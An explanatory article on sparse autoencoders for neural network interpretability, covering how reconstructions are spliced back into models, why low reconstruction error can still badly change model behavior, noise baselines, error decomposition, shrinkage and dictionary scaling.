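# How reconstruction choices in sparse autoencoders change a model's behavior

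## Sparse autoencoders and how a reconstruction is put back into a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one, which are the numbers the larger network computes partway through its work. The SAE rewrites these activations as a short list of active features, then rebuilds them from that list. This reconstruction is never quite the same as the original, so researchers often put it back into the larger network to find out whether the difference matters.

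In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) put SAE reconstructions back into π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Its success rate on simulated tasks fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the SAE's normalized error, the usual measure of how far reconstructions are from the original activations, was at most 0.05.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

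Nearly all the networks in this field are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of a word. In a robot policy, a model that picks a robot's movements, a token can also be a patch of the camera image or one part of the coming action (*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, 2026). The network turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic on vectors. In the part of the robot policy π0.5 that generates movements, d is 1,024.

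The arithmetic happens in layers, one after another (18 of them in that part of π0.5). A layer has two main components. Attention brings in information from other tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can come to reflect a river earlier in the sentence. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to what was already there:

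vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, describes the residual stream at any depth as the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the components have added since. In an ordinary language model, it is also the only route from earlier layers to later ones, so replacing it at one layer replaces everything the later layers receive.

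After the last layer, a language model converts the residual stream into a probability for each possible next token. A robot policy converts its final vectors into movements.

### Why researchers want a dictionary

These vectors are hard to read because most of their 1,024 entries don't stand for just one thing. A single entry, or neuron, often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, a property researchers call polysemanticity.

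The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents far more features than its activations have entries by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own entry. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular, and these interfere with each other very little as long as only a few are in use at once. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of a few feature directions. The full set of directions that an SAE learns is called its dictionary.

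With a good dictionary, a researcher could look up which features are active when a model gives a strange answer, or turn one down and watch what changes. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) had uses like these in mind when they released *Gemma Scope*, a set of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. The applications they hope for include fixing hallucinations, debugging unexpected behavior and preventing deception by autonomous agents.

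Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons, and that some representations do not behave like straight directions. An SAE cannot exactly rebuild any part of an activation that is not a sum of a few directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) may have encountered this limit in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, when they trained SAEs of increasing size on OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4 models. The curves they fitted to the error worked substantially better with a floor above zero. Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor may come from other kinds of structure in the activations or from noise.

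### Inside the autoencoder

Researchers applied dictionary learning to natural images in the 1990s, before SAEs existed. The classical methods find the weights for each input by solving a new optimization problem, which is too slow for the number of activations a modern language model produces. An SAE learns an encoder once and then computes the weights for any new activation in a single pass.

**Encoding.** Call the activation x. The encoder subtracts an offset b, multiplies by a matrix E and adds a second offset c:

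a = E(x − b) + c

The result has m entries, one raw score per feature, and m is much larger than d. Grant and colleagues made m up to eight times d, which gives 8,192 features for the 1,024 numbers in π0.5's movement-generating part. The Gemma Scope dictionaries have between about 16,000 and about a million features, and the largest one that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had 16 million.

**Sparsifying.** The next step sets most of the raw scores to zero. Three rules for doing this are common, and they treat scores such as 3.0, 1.1, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.2 differently.

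- ReLU sets negative scores to zero and keeps the rest, here four of the five. That is not very sparse, so training adds a penalty on the sum of the surviving values (the L1 penalty), which pushes small ones to zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest scores. With k = 2, only 3.0 and 1.1 survive. Grant and colleagues used k = 64.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, learned in training, and zeroes anything below it. If every threshold were 0.3, then 3.0, 1.1 and 0.4 would survive.

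The L1 penalty limits how many features are active, but it also grows with the size of each feature's value, so it shrinks every value toward zero, even for features that are clearly present. TopK avoids this shrinkage because it has no such penalty. JumpReLU, in the form that Lieberum and colleagues trained, penalizes the number of active features but not the size of their values. It also lets that number vary from token to token, while TopK fixes it.

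**Decoding.** The sparse list of values, z, now goes through a second matrix D, whose columns are the feature directions:

x̂ = Dz + b

This x̂ is the reconstruction. The reconstruction error is the vector left over, x − x̂.

**Training.** The standard loss, which training makes as small as it can over a very large number of activations, is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. A TopK SAE doesn't need the L1 penalty, but its loss usually includes an extra term that revives features that have stopped activating. A JumpReLU SAE replaces ‖z‖₁ with the number of active features. Training also usually fixes the length of each column of D at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the L1 penalty without making z any sparser, by halving all the values in z and doubling the columns of D.

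*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for including a sparsity term, which is that an SAE without one can reproduce its input without separating anything into meaningful features. But a very sparse, very accurate SAE can also be worthless. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per input. It could hold a separate entry for every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction and the greatest possible sparsity but no insight into the model.

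### Two numbers for a dictionary: FVU and L0

Researchers usually describe a trained SAE by its accuracy and sparsity. They measure accuracy with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. An SAE that always returned the average activation would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0. Explained variance, or R², is 1 minus FVU.

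For example, the four activations (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2) have a mean of (0, 0). Each is at a squared distance of 4 from the mean, so the variance is 4. If the SAE reconstructs the first as (1.6, 0.2), the entries are off by 0.4 and 0.2, so the squared error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. If the other three reconstructions have the same squared error, the FVU is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05.

The normalized error (FVU) in the π0.5 case has an upper limit of 0.05. Because FVU compares squared lengths, a value of 0.05 means the reconstructions miss by roughly 22% of an activation's typical distance from the mean (√0.05 ≈ 0.22). FVU is also an average, so three perfect reconstructions and a fourth with a normalized squared error of 0.2 would give the same value.

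The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of active features per input. If the four activations above switch on 1, 2, 2 and 3 features, L0 is 2. In a TopK SAE, L0 is k.

### Splicing

Neither number involves running the rest of the model. To see what a reconstruction does to behavior, researchers splice it in:

1. Run the model on some input up to layer ℓ and take the activation x at each token.
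2. Encode x into its few active features.
3. Decode those features into x̂.
4. Write x̂ back into the model where x was.
5. Run the remaining layers as usual.
6. Compare the output with what the untouched model produces.

The model's own weights stay the same throughout. In the fourth step, a researcher can either discard the reconstruction error (replacement write-back) or keep it by adding only the changes made to the features (residual write-back). The 3.3% figure for π0.5 comes from replacement write-back, with an SAE that averaged the vectors of 50 action tokens into one before encoding.

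The measure to compare in the last step depends on the model. For language models, the standard measure is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. Lower is better. Delta loss is the rise in cross-entropy that a splice causes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports it for nine language models under the name "splice cost". For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, splicing in a standard SAE raised the loss by 0.089 from 2.725, so the model's typical (geometric-mean) probability for the correct token fell from about 6.6% to about 6.0%. Across the nine models, the rise ranged from 0.080 to 0.238.

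Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the spliced model's output distribution is from the original model's, regardless of which token actually comes next. It can detect changes that delta loss misses. Suppose the original model gives 60% to the correct next token and 30% and 10% to two wrong ones, and the splice swaps the 30 and the 10. Cross-entropy on that token stays the same, because the correct token still has 60%, but the KL divergence is about 0.22, where identical distributions would give 0. Some researchers now report this kind of measure alongside the older ones. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies SAEs to a transformer for patients' disease histories, scores each SAE on FVU, sparsity and KL divergence.

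A robot policy doesn't predict a next word, so a reconstruction can instead be judged by how well the policy performs its tasks. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues compare the policy's success rate with the original activation to its success rate with the reconstruction in its place. Grant and colleagues judge their SAEs the same way. The test is demanding because the reconstruction is used throughout the attempt, and a slightly wrong movement changes the next camera image.

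### Distance and behavior

The squared error in the SAE's training loss measures the distance between an activation and its reconstruction, but not how the difference affects the remaining layers. Lieberum and colleagues report FVU only as a secondary metric and note that it leaves out the causal effect of any error on the model's loss. Gao and colleagues write that better reconstruction at a given sparsity is not the end goal. The goal is to understand what a model does, and sometimes to change it. If the model's behavior changes when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, either the discarded error contained information the model was using or the reconstruction itself disturbs the later layers. In both cases, the list of active features doesn't fully explain why the model behaved as it did.

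Squared error is a useful but imperfect proxy for how much an SAE damages a model's predictions. In their 2024 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that, with sparsity held fixed, larger dictionaries lowered both the squared error and the damage along a smooth curve. But they also found, on GPT-2 small, that TopK SAEs did less damage than other kinds at the same squared error. The π0.5 result is a much more extreme case of this mismatch. It remains to be worked out which choices in building and inserting an SAE determine how much of a model's behavior survives, and when a low reconstruction error is good evidence that the behavior has survived.

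## Why a small reconstruction error can change the output a lot

The layers after the point where the reconstruction is inserted respond strongly to changes in some directions and hardly at all to changes in others, but squared error weights all directions equally. Two reconstructions with the same squared error can therefore change the output by very different amounts.

### The direction of the error

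Suppose a splice changes one token's activation by a small vector e. This vector is the negative of the reconstruction error, but the sign makes no difference below. It changes the next-token probabilities in two steps.

The remaining layers turn the activation into a final vector. If the reconstruction error e is small, it changes the final vector by about Je, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each entry of the final vector changes with each entry of the activation.

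The model then uses the final vector to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities. Raising all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, so an error matters only if it changes some scores more than others. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its current probability. If two tokens have 50% each, and the splice raises one score by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, the variance is 0.01 and the KL divergence is about 0.005. For a small change d in the final vector, the variance is dᵀHd, where H is the Fisher information matrix of the output with respect to that vector.

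Together, the two steps give

KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe, where G = JᵀHJ

KL divergence is zero when the model's output doesn't change and can never be negative, so it has no term proportional to a small reconstruction error e. It grows roughly with e², so doubling a small error roughly quadruples the KL divergence.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) proves this formula for activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. The proof holds for any small change, including one that an SAE causes. The formula leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the error's length, so it becomes unreliable for large errors.

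Squared error is eᵀe, which is the same expression without the G. It would track the KL divergence perfectly only if G weighted every direction equally. Take an activation with two entries and suppose that

G = diag(10, 0.1)

so that the output is a hundred times as sensitive to the first entry as to the second. Now take an error with a squared length of 0.04:

- Along the first entry, the KL divergence is ½ × 10 × 0.04 = 0.2.
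- Along the second, it is ½ × 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.002.
- Over random directions, it averages halfway between the two, at 0.101.

An SAE with a smaller squared error can change the output more. For example, an SAE with a squared error of 0.004, all along the first entry, causes a KL divergence of 0.02. An SAE with a squared error of 0.04 along the second entry causes a KL divergence one tenth as large, yet training on squared error favors the first SAE.

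In real models, sensitivity is even more uneven across directions than in this example. Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 entries. When the directions are ranked from most to least sensitive, sensitivity falls by more than a factor of a million within the first few hundred. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions that account for most of the sensitivity, was between 2% and 17% of the 768, depending on the layer. For the early and middle layers of two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the estimated effective rank was below 0.2% of 4,096, or about eight directions. This estimate is rougher because it comes from an approximation that keeps only 50 directions. G also depends on the activation, so an error that is harmless for one token may matter for another.

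*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequence for SAEs as a mismatch between the training objective and the geometry of the model's predictions. Activations that are close together by ordinary distance may have very different effects on the output, and distant ones may have similar effects. The formula doesn't determine which way SAE errors point. They could fall mostly in harmless directions, and then squared error would exaggerate the damage.

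### Reconstructions against random points at the same distance

Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 on GPT-2 small. The SAEs were an early kind, trained on the residual stream with an L1 penalty, and had 32 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. For each of 2 million tokens, Gurnee measured the distance between the activation and its reconstruction, then picked a random point at the same distance from the activation, so that both had the same squared error. Working on one layer at a time, Gurnee replaced the activations of all tokens with either the reconstructions or the random points and compared the model's outputs.

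The reconstructions degraded the model's output more than the random points did at every layer. Their average KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer, and their delta loss was roughly 2 to 4 times as high. The whole distribution of KL values was shifted upward, so the higher averages were not due to a few tokens with extreme values.

The L1 penalty shrinks reconstructions, but the harm came from their direction rather than their length. When Gurnee kept each original activation's direction but scaled it to the length of its reconstruction, the KL divergence was almost zero. Stretching the reconstructions to the correct length made the damage slightly worse.

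Errors accumulating across tokens can't be the main reason SAE reconstructions change the output more than random points do. Accumulation could contribute, because SAE errors at neighboring tokens may resemble each other and add up as attention combines them, while independent random errors would partly cancel. But Gurnee tested replacing the activation of only one token, at position 32, in 16,000 texts. All the KL values fell, as expected from a smaller intervention, but the reconstruction's KL at that token was still more than twice the random point's. The same was true at the following token for every layer except the last.

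The damage varies a lot between tokens, which the averages don't show. For individual tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from 500 random points per token. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, but many others did far more. Tokens with a large gap between the two at one layer tended to have a large gap at other layers too, so some tokens in some contexts seem to be persistently hard for SAEs. Gurnee found no obvious pattern in which tokens these were, and no correlation with how common a token was.

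The gap was much smaller for SAEs trained on attention outputs, where the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 1.7. At the low end, the reconstruction was slightly less harmful than noise. The reconstructions' length accounted for more of the remaining difference. A smaller gap is expected because replacing an attention output leaves the earlier layers' contributions to the residual stream in place.

### A fairer kind of noise

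The main objection to this experiment is that random noise is too weak a comparison. Gurnee imagined activations that have 1,000 dimensions but occupy only 500 of them, where the other 500 have little effect on the model's output. Random noise spreads over all 1,000, so half of its squared length falls in dimensions that barely matter. An SAE trained on real activations makes its errors within the occupied 500, so they do twice as much damage as the noise. In that case, the extra damage would not indicate any flaw in the SAE beyond the size of its error.

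Gurnee's ratios do not seem extreme when the same arithmetic is applied to the measurements by Wang and colleagues. If GPT-2 small's sensitivity were spread evenly over 2% to 17% of the dimensions, an error confined to those dimensions would do about 6 to 50 times as much damage as random noise.

Activations are spread unevenly through their space. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports an extreme case in a vision model, in which one direction holds 96% of the variance. An SAE for that model had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.013 over all image patches but 0.34 on the content patches alone. When the researchers intervened on 50 neurons, the top direction's share of the variance fell to about 4%, and the two FVUs were nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.43. Uneven activations can therefore make an SAE's reconstruction score look too good, as well as distort comparisons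 with noise.

Random noise could, in principle, be the stronger disturbance. A random direction almost certainly points away from the region where activations lie, and moving an activation outside that region might itself disrupt the model. To address this concern, *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), a study of using SAE features to suppress personal information in language models, adds a control. For each feature it tests, it picks 20 others from the same dictionary and applies changes of equal size along their directions.

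In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) determined the direction of the bias for GPT-2 small. They generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. (The covariance records how much activations vary in each direction and which entries vary together.) They used the difference between two artificial activations as the direction of the noise and scaled it to the desired length. They also tried the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts.

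This noise tends to be larger in directions where activations vary more. If the output is also more sensitive to those directions, the noise changes the output more than random noise of the same length does. In the two-entry example, suppose activations vary mainly along the first entry, so that the matched noise has 90% of its squared length there on average. The expected KL divergence is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.002, or about 0.18, compared with 0.101 for random noise of the same length.

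In an earlier attempt at a better baseline, *Activation Plateaus and Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) moved each activation toward another one, real or artificial. This also removes part of the original activation, which turns out to be especially disruptive. An SAE's error need not do this, so the comparison unfairly favored the SAE. Lee and Heimersheim avoid this problem by using the difference between two other activations.

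Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's comparison with the matched noise. They first confirmed that reconstructions change the output much more than random noise of the same length. The covariance-matched noise also changed the output more than random noise did, and its average KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the two averages were nearly the same for SAEs at several sparsity levels. The noise from pairs of real activations gave similar results.

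The agreement was better at some layers than at others, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. They compared averages, and they report that the pattern was less clear in the individual curves they examined. The result applies to ordinary SAEs. For SAEs trained on the model's output, the damage stays low at first and then rises steeply as the error grows.

Most of Gurnee's gap therefore seems to come from the choice of noise. This makes SAE errors easier to explain, but they are still as harmful, since the KL divergence of the spliced model doesn't depend on the baseline. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the SAE error did about as much damage as noise shaped like ordinary activations. If the dictionary had captured nearly everything the later layers use, the leftover error would lie mostly in directions they ignore and would do much less damage than that noise.

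A small reconstruction error may change the output a lot because of its direction. When the SAE gives a feature a slightly wrong value, the resulting error points along that feature's direction. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving an activation along SAE feature directions changed GPT-2's output more than moving it in random directions. Even an SAE that had found the right features would therefore make some errors that change the output more than errors in random directions would.

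### Activations built from SAE features

If features were independent, the model should respond to any plausible combination of them as it would to a real activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* by building artificial activations from an SAE's dictionary.

Their test relies on a pattern Heimersheim and Mendel had described. When researchers push an activation gradually toward another real activation, the model's final vector changes slowly at first and then abruptly. When they push toward an artificial activation with the right mean and covariance, the abrupt change comes later. The position of the abrupt change can therefore show whether the model responds to a target as it does to a real activation.

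Giglemiani and colleagues worked at layer 1 of GPT-2 small, on the last token of ten-token texts. They moved each activation in up to 100 steps of length 0.5 (a typical activation has a length of about 56) and recorded the step at which the final vector was changing fastest. They built synthetic targets from the list of features active in a real activation, in two main ways. The simpler method replaced each feature with another that is active about equally often and kept the original feature's value. The second method also preserved the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

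| Target of the push | Average step of fastest change | Difference from real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| SAE reconstruction of a real activation | 41.5 | 0.02 |
| Features with matched frequencies and angles | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Features with matched frequencies only | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Artificial activation with matched mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |

The last column is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

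Synthetic activations that matched only the feature frequencies of real ones were poor imitations. Preserving the angles between features as well brought them much closer, so a real activation isn't just a collection of features, and which features occur together also matters. Real activations are surrounded by a plateau, a region in which small changes have little effect on the final vector. Even the synthetic activations that preserved the angles had less pronounced plateaus.

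The actual reconstructions behaved much more like real activations than the mixtures did. Pushing toward a reconstruction had almost the same effect as pushing toward the real activation it stood for, and reconstructions had plateaus too. At least at this layer, a reconstruction doesn't seem to put the model in a wholly unfamiliar state. Giglemiani and colleagues found a small systematic difference when they adjusted the steps for the distance to the target. The jump then came at step 53.3 on average for reconstructions and 51.6 for real activations, which they take as a sign of some lost information.

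This evidence is narrower than Gurnee's. It covers only the last token at one early layer, and it measures how the model responds as an activation is moved toward a different one. It doesn't measure how much the model's predictions worsen when an activation is replaced with its own reconstruction, so a reconstruction can resemble a real activation in this test and still lead to worse predictions.

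A flat KL divergence curve is weak evidence that the later layers are correcting errors, because the quadratic formula predicts a slow start anyway. Giglemiani and colleagues saw the same slow start and sudden rise in KL when they pushed the model's last vector in a straight line, with no layers left to create a plateau. They therefore measured changes in the final vector instead.

### The predictable and unpredictable parts of the error

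To understand the damage in a different way, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for structure in the error itself. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, they studied several hundred published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a single matrix B on 150,000 activations so that Bx came as close as possible to the SAE's error on activation x, then tested it on another 97,000.

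The matrix B predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE, and often about half. It could not have done this if SAE errors were pure noise. The size of the error was even more predictable. For most SAEs, a linear formula explained between 70% and 95% of the variance in the error's squared length across tokens, though less in the first and last few layers. Large SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, and Gurnee had similarly found that some tokens were hard to reconstruct at several layers.

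Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the rest the nonlinear error. Suppose a dictionary lacks a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. The SAE will leave that feature out of every reconstruction, and a matrix that keeps only that direction will reproduce the omission exactly. A matrix can't reproduce mistakes that come from the SAE switching features on and off, because that step isn't linear.

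In the middle layers of both Gemma models, with L0 held fixed, larger dictionaries reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. For example, if an SAE has an FVU of 0.20, of which 0.10 is nonlinear, and a larger dictionary lowers the total to 0.15, the nonlinear part is still 0.10 and now makes up two thirds of the error. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat.

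Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that the linear error consists largely of features the SAE has not yet learned, along with dense structure that no short list of features can hold. They suspect that much of the nonlinear error is something the SAE itself introduces. Two experiments support a real difference between the parts:

- They trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B SAE, where the two parts were about equal in size. The new SAE for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 59%. The features from the linear part were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable in an automated test.
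- They built artificial activations for which they knew the true features, then added noise either to the activations or to the reconstructions. The method attributed the noise to the correct source fairly accurately, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90.

In a third experiment, Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best feature values, using the same dictionary and the same number of features. The search lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear part. This suggests that the nonlinear error doesn't come mainly from poorly chosen feature values, and that its cause may lie in the dictionary or in the activations themselves. Zaher and colleagues offer evidence that it lies in the activations. A few straight directions can approximate a curved surface but not match it exactly, and when they trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces, the error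 remaining at the largest dictionary size depended mainly on how curved the surface was.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the SAE's reconstruction error made Gemma 2 9B's predictions worse. Engels and colleagues spliced reconstructions into layer 20 and added back one part of the error at a time. Each part reversed a share of the increase in loss caused by the splice, roughly in proportion to its size, with the linear part perhaps reversing slightly more than its share.

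This result also qualifies the idea that a few directions are especially dangerous, because average damage was roughly proportional to size across these two large portions of the error. Each portion mixes sensitive and insensitive directions, and averaging over many tokens evens out the differences. Squared error can therefore work tolerably well for comparing similar SAEs on average, but still fail badly for a particular token or for an error concentrated in sensitive directions.

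### Larger and newer models

Whether Gurnee's gap persists in larger models is still an open question, and the later evidence is indirect. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher and colleagues, 2026) studied SAEs at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but it cites the several-fold gap as a known problem and does not measure it again.

Some evidence suggests that the gap between reconstructions and random noise should be at least as large. The estimates for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B put nearly all the output's sensitivity in a few directions, which random noise would mostly miss. An ordinary SAE error could therefore change the output several times as much as random noise does. But the estimates do not show how often SAE errors fall in those directions, and covariance-matched noise might again close most of the gap.

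GPT-2 small is a poor guide to how the damage varies with depth in other models. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) compared the outputs of spliced and original models layer by layer. In Llama-3-8B, splicing in SAEs at later layers gave lower KL divergence even over short stretches of text, apart from any growth of the error through the remaining layers. In GPT-2 small, the study's bounds on the mismatch were about the same at every depth. The paper attributes the difference largely to how each model and its SAEs were trained.

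Limited evidence also suggests that reconstruction error may be a worse guide to behavior in larger models. A blog post, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), compares SAEs for two sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. At the middle layer, explained variance was higher for the 410-million-parameter model than for the 70-million-parameter one at all six sparsity levels, but a score for how well the spliced model still predicted text was lower at all six. With k = 64, explained variance was 0.057 higher and the prediction score was 0.027 lower. The SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens, and both models are small by current standards. The post also has no noise baseline, so the lower scores could come from larger models being more sensitive to any error of a given relative size. Separating these explanations would require running Gurnee's comparison on a current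 model, with both random and covariance-matched noise at every layer.

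## Sparsity level, dictionary size and training data

Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many features can be active at once, how many the dictionary contains and which text the training activations come from. These choices and the method used to enforce sparsity affect both the size and direction of the reconstruction error.

### Shrinkage

Suppose an activation contains one feature with a true value of v, and the SAE already has the right direction for it. If the SAE gives the feature a value of z, the L1 training loss is

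(v − z)² + λz

If a feature's true value is v and the autoencoder gives it the activation z ≥ 0, the loss with an L1 penalty is (v − z)² + λz. For v above λ/2, this is smallest at z = v − λ/2. With v = 3 and λ = 1, training favors an activation of 2.5, which has a loss of 2.75, over the correct value of 3, which has a loss of 3. A feature with a true value of 0.4 gets an activation of zero because 0.4 is less than λ/2.

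The resulting errors lie along the directions of features that are present, and Lee and Heimersheim found that GPT-2's output is more sensitive to SAE feature directions than to random ones. Shrinkage may also partly explain why stretching didn't help Gurnee's reconstructions. For example, if the penalty shrinks two features from 3 and 1 to 2.5 and 0.5, stretching keeps their ratio at 5 to 1 instead of restoring it to 3 to 1.

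In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, traced the problem to the two jobs of an SAE's encoder. It detects which features are present, which requires some pressure toward sparsity, and it estimates their values, which the same pressure distorts. Their Gated SAE does the two jobs separately:

value of a feature = (1 if its gate score is above 0, otherwise 0) × its magnitude score

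The L1 penalty applies only to the gate scores. An extra term in the training loss penalizes poor reconstruction from the positive gate scores. This term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that it can't distort the dictionary.

Because the gate and magnitude scores use the same encoder directions, with different scales and offsets, a Gated encoder is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU one. An ordinary ReLU encoder can set scores below 0.3 to zero only by subtracting 0.3 from every score, which turns 3.0 into 2.7. A JumpReLU encoder sets the same scores to zero without changing the 3.0. TopK, which has no L1 penalty, also leaves the scores it keeps unchanged.

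Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and L1 SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 7B. The L1 reconstructions were systematically too short, and a stronger penalty made them shorter still, while the Gated ones had about the right length. At many sites, the Gated SAEs reached the same loss recovered with half as many active features, even though the L1 SAEs had 50% larger dictionaries to equalize training compute.

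Most of that improvement did not come from correcting the values. When the researchers froze an L1 SAE's directions and learned new scales and offsets for its features, the shrinkage disappeared, but the fraction of loss recovered rose only slightly. Gao and colleagues similarly kept each reconstruction's active features and searched for better values. On average, the search raised the values in ReLU SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. It reduced the damage to next-token predictions in both kinds but closed only part of the gap between them. The L1 penalty therefore seems to do most of its harm by making the SAE learn worse directions.

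### Larger dictionaries

With more features to choose from, an SAE can usually find a closer match using the same number of them. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the FVU of their TopK SAEs for GPT-4, where n is the number of features in the dictionary:

FVU = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The second term doesn't contain n, so it is the error that would remain with an unlimited dictionary. The formula gives these values:

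| Features in the dictionary | FVU at k = 32 | FVU at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At k = 32 active features, a dictionary 128 times as large lowers the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by 0.12. With the smaller dictionary, allowing four times as many active features lowers it by 0.08. The formula applies to SAEs trained until they stop improving, and only when k is small compared with the number of entries in the activation. Larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

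A dictionary can be much smaller in practice than its nominal size because many features stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features stopped activating when they took no countermeasures, which substantially increased the squared error. With countermeasures, only 7% stopped activating in their 16-million-feature SAE. Even so, splicing that SAE into GPT-4 raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

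### Comparing SAEs of different designs

The smooth relation that Gao and colleagues found between squared error and damage, with L0 fixed and only the dictionary size changing, is a power law:

delta loss = c × (squared error)^p

KL divergence followed a power law too. When it is plotted against squared error on logarithmic axes, SAEs of one design fall on a straight line, so a researcher could estimate the KL divergence for a new dictionary size from its squared error alone.

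But the constants c and p come from SAEs of one design and can differ for another. The damage depends on how much of the error lies in sensitive directions, according to the formula KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe. If a larger dictionary shrinks the error without changing its mix of directions, KL divergence falls in proportion to squared error, but a different design may produce a different mix.

In the earlier example, with G = diag(10, 0.1), the output is a hundred times as sensitive to one entry as to the other. If design A puts 20% of its squared error along the sensitive entry and design B puts 10% there, then at a squared error of 0.04, A causes a KL divergence of about 0.042 and B about 0.022. At a squared error of 0.06, B causes about 0.033. Ranking by squared error would order the SAEs correctly within each design, but it would favor A at 0.04 over B at 0.06, even though B has the lower KL divergence.

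The results for TopK are consistent with this. In a comparison with 32,768 features, TopK and Gated SAEs had similar squared errors at the same sparsity. In another, on GPT-2 small with 131,072 features, TopK had a lower delta loss than Gated and every other design tested. The two comparisons aren't perfectly matched because their dictionary sizes differ, but Gao and colleagues also found an advantage for TopK at equal squared error, with L0 fixed at 128. Shrinkage might explain an advantage over L1 SAEs, but not over Gated SAEs, which don't have that problem.

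The power law can fail even for a single SAE. Gao and colleagues took trained TopK SAEs and changed k without retraining them. Squared error kept improving until k was slightly above its original value, then became much worse as k rose further. The damage to the model's predictions changed less. Training with two values of k at once largely fixed the problem but slightly reduced accuracy at the original k.

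### The number of active features

Raising k can improve the output far more than explained variance suggests. The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* gives an example from the middle layer of Pythia 410M. Between k = 8 and k = 64, explained variance rose only from 0.961 to 0.979, but the increase in cross-entropy caused by splicing in the reconstruction fell from 73% of the model's original loss to 19%.

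If k is too small, the SAE can also learn the wrong features. Suppose feature A points along (1, 0) and feature B along (0, 1), and the SAE can activate only one feature per input (k = 1). Half the inputs contain only A, and half contain both, so the activations are (1, 0) and (1, 1).

- With the correct direction for A, the SAE rebuilds (1, 0) perfectly but misses B in (1, 1). The squared errors are 0 and 1, for an average of 0.5.
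- With the mixed direction (0.8, 0.6), the squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, for an average of 0.2.

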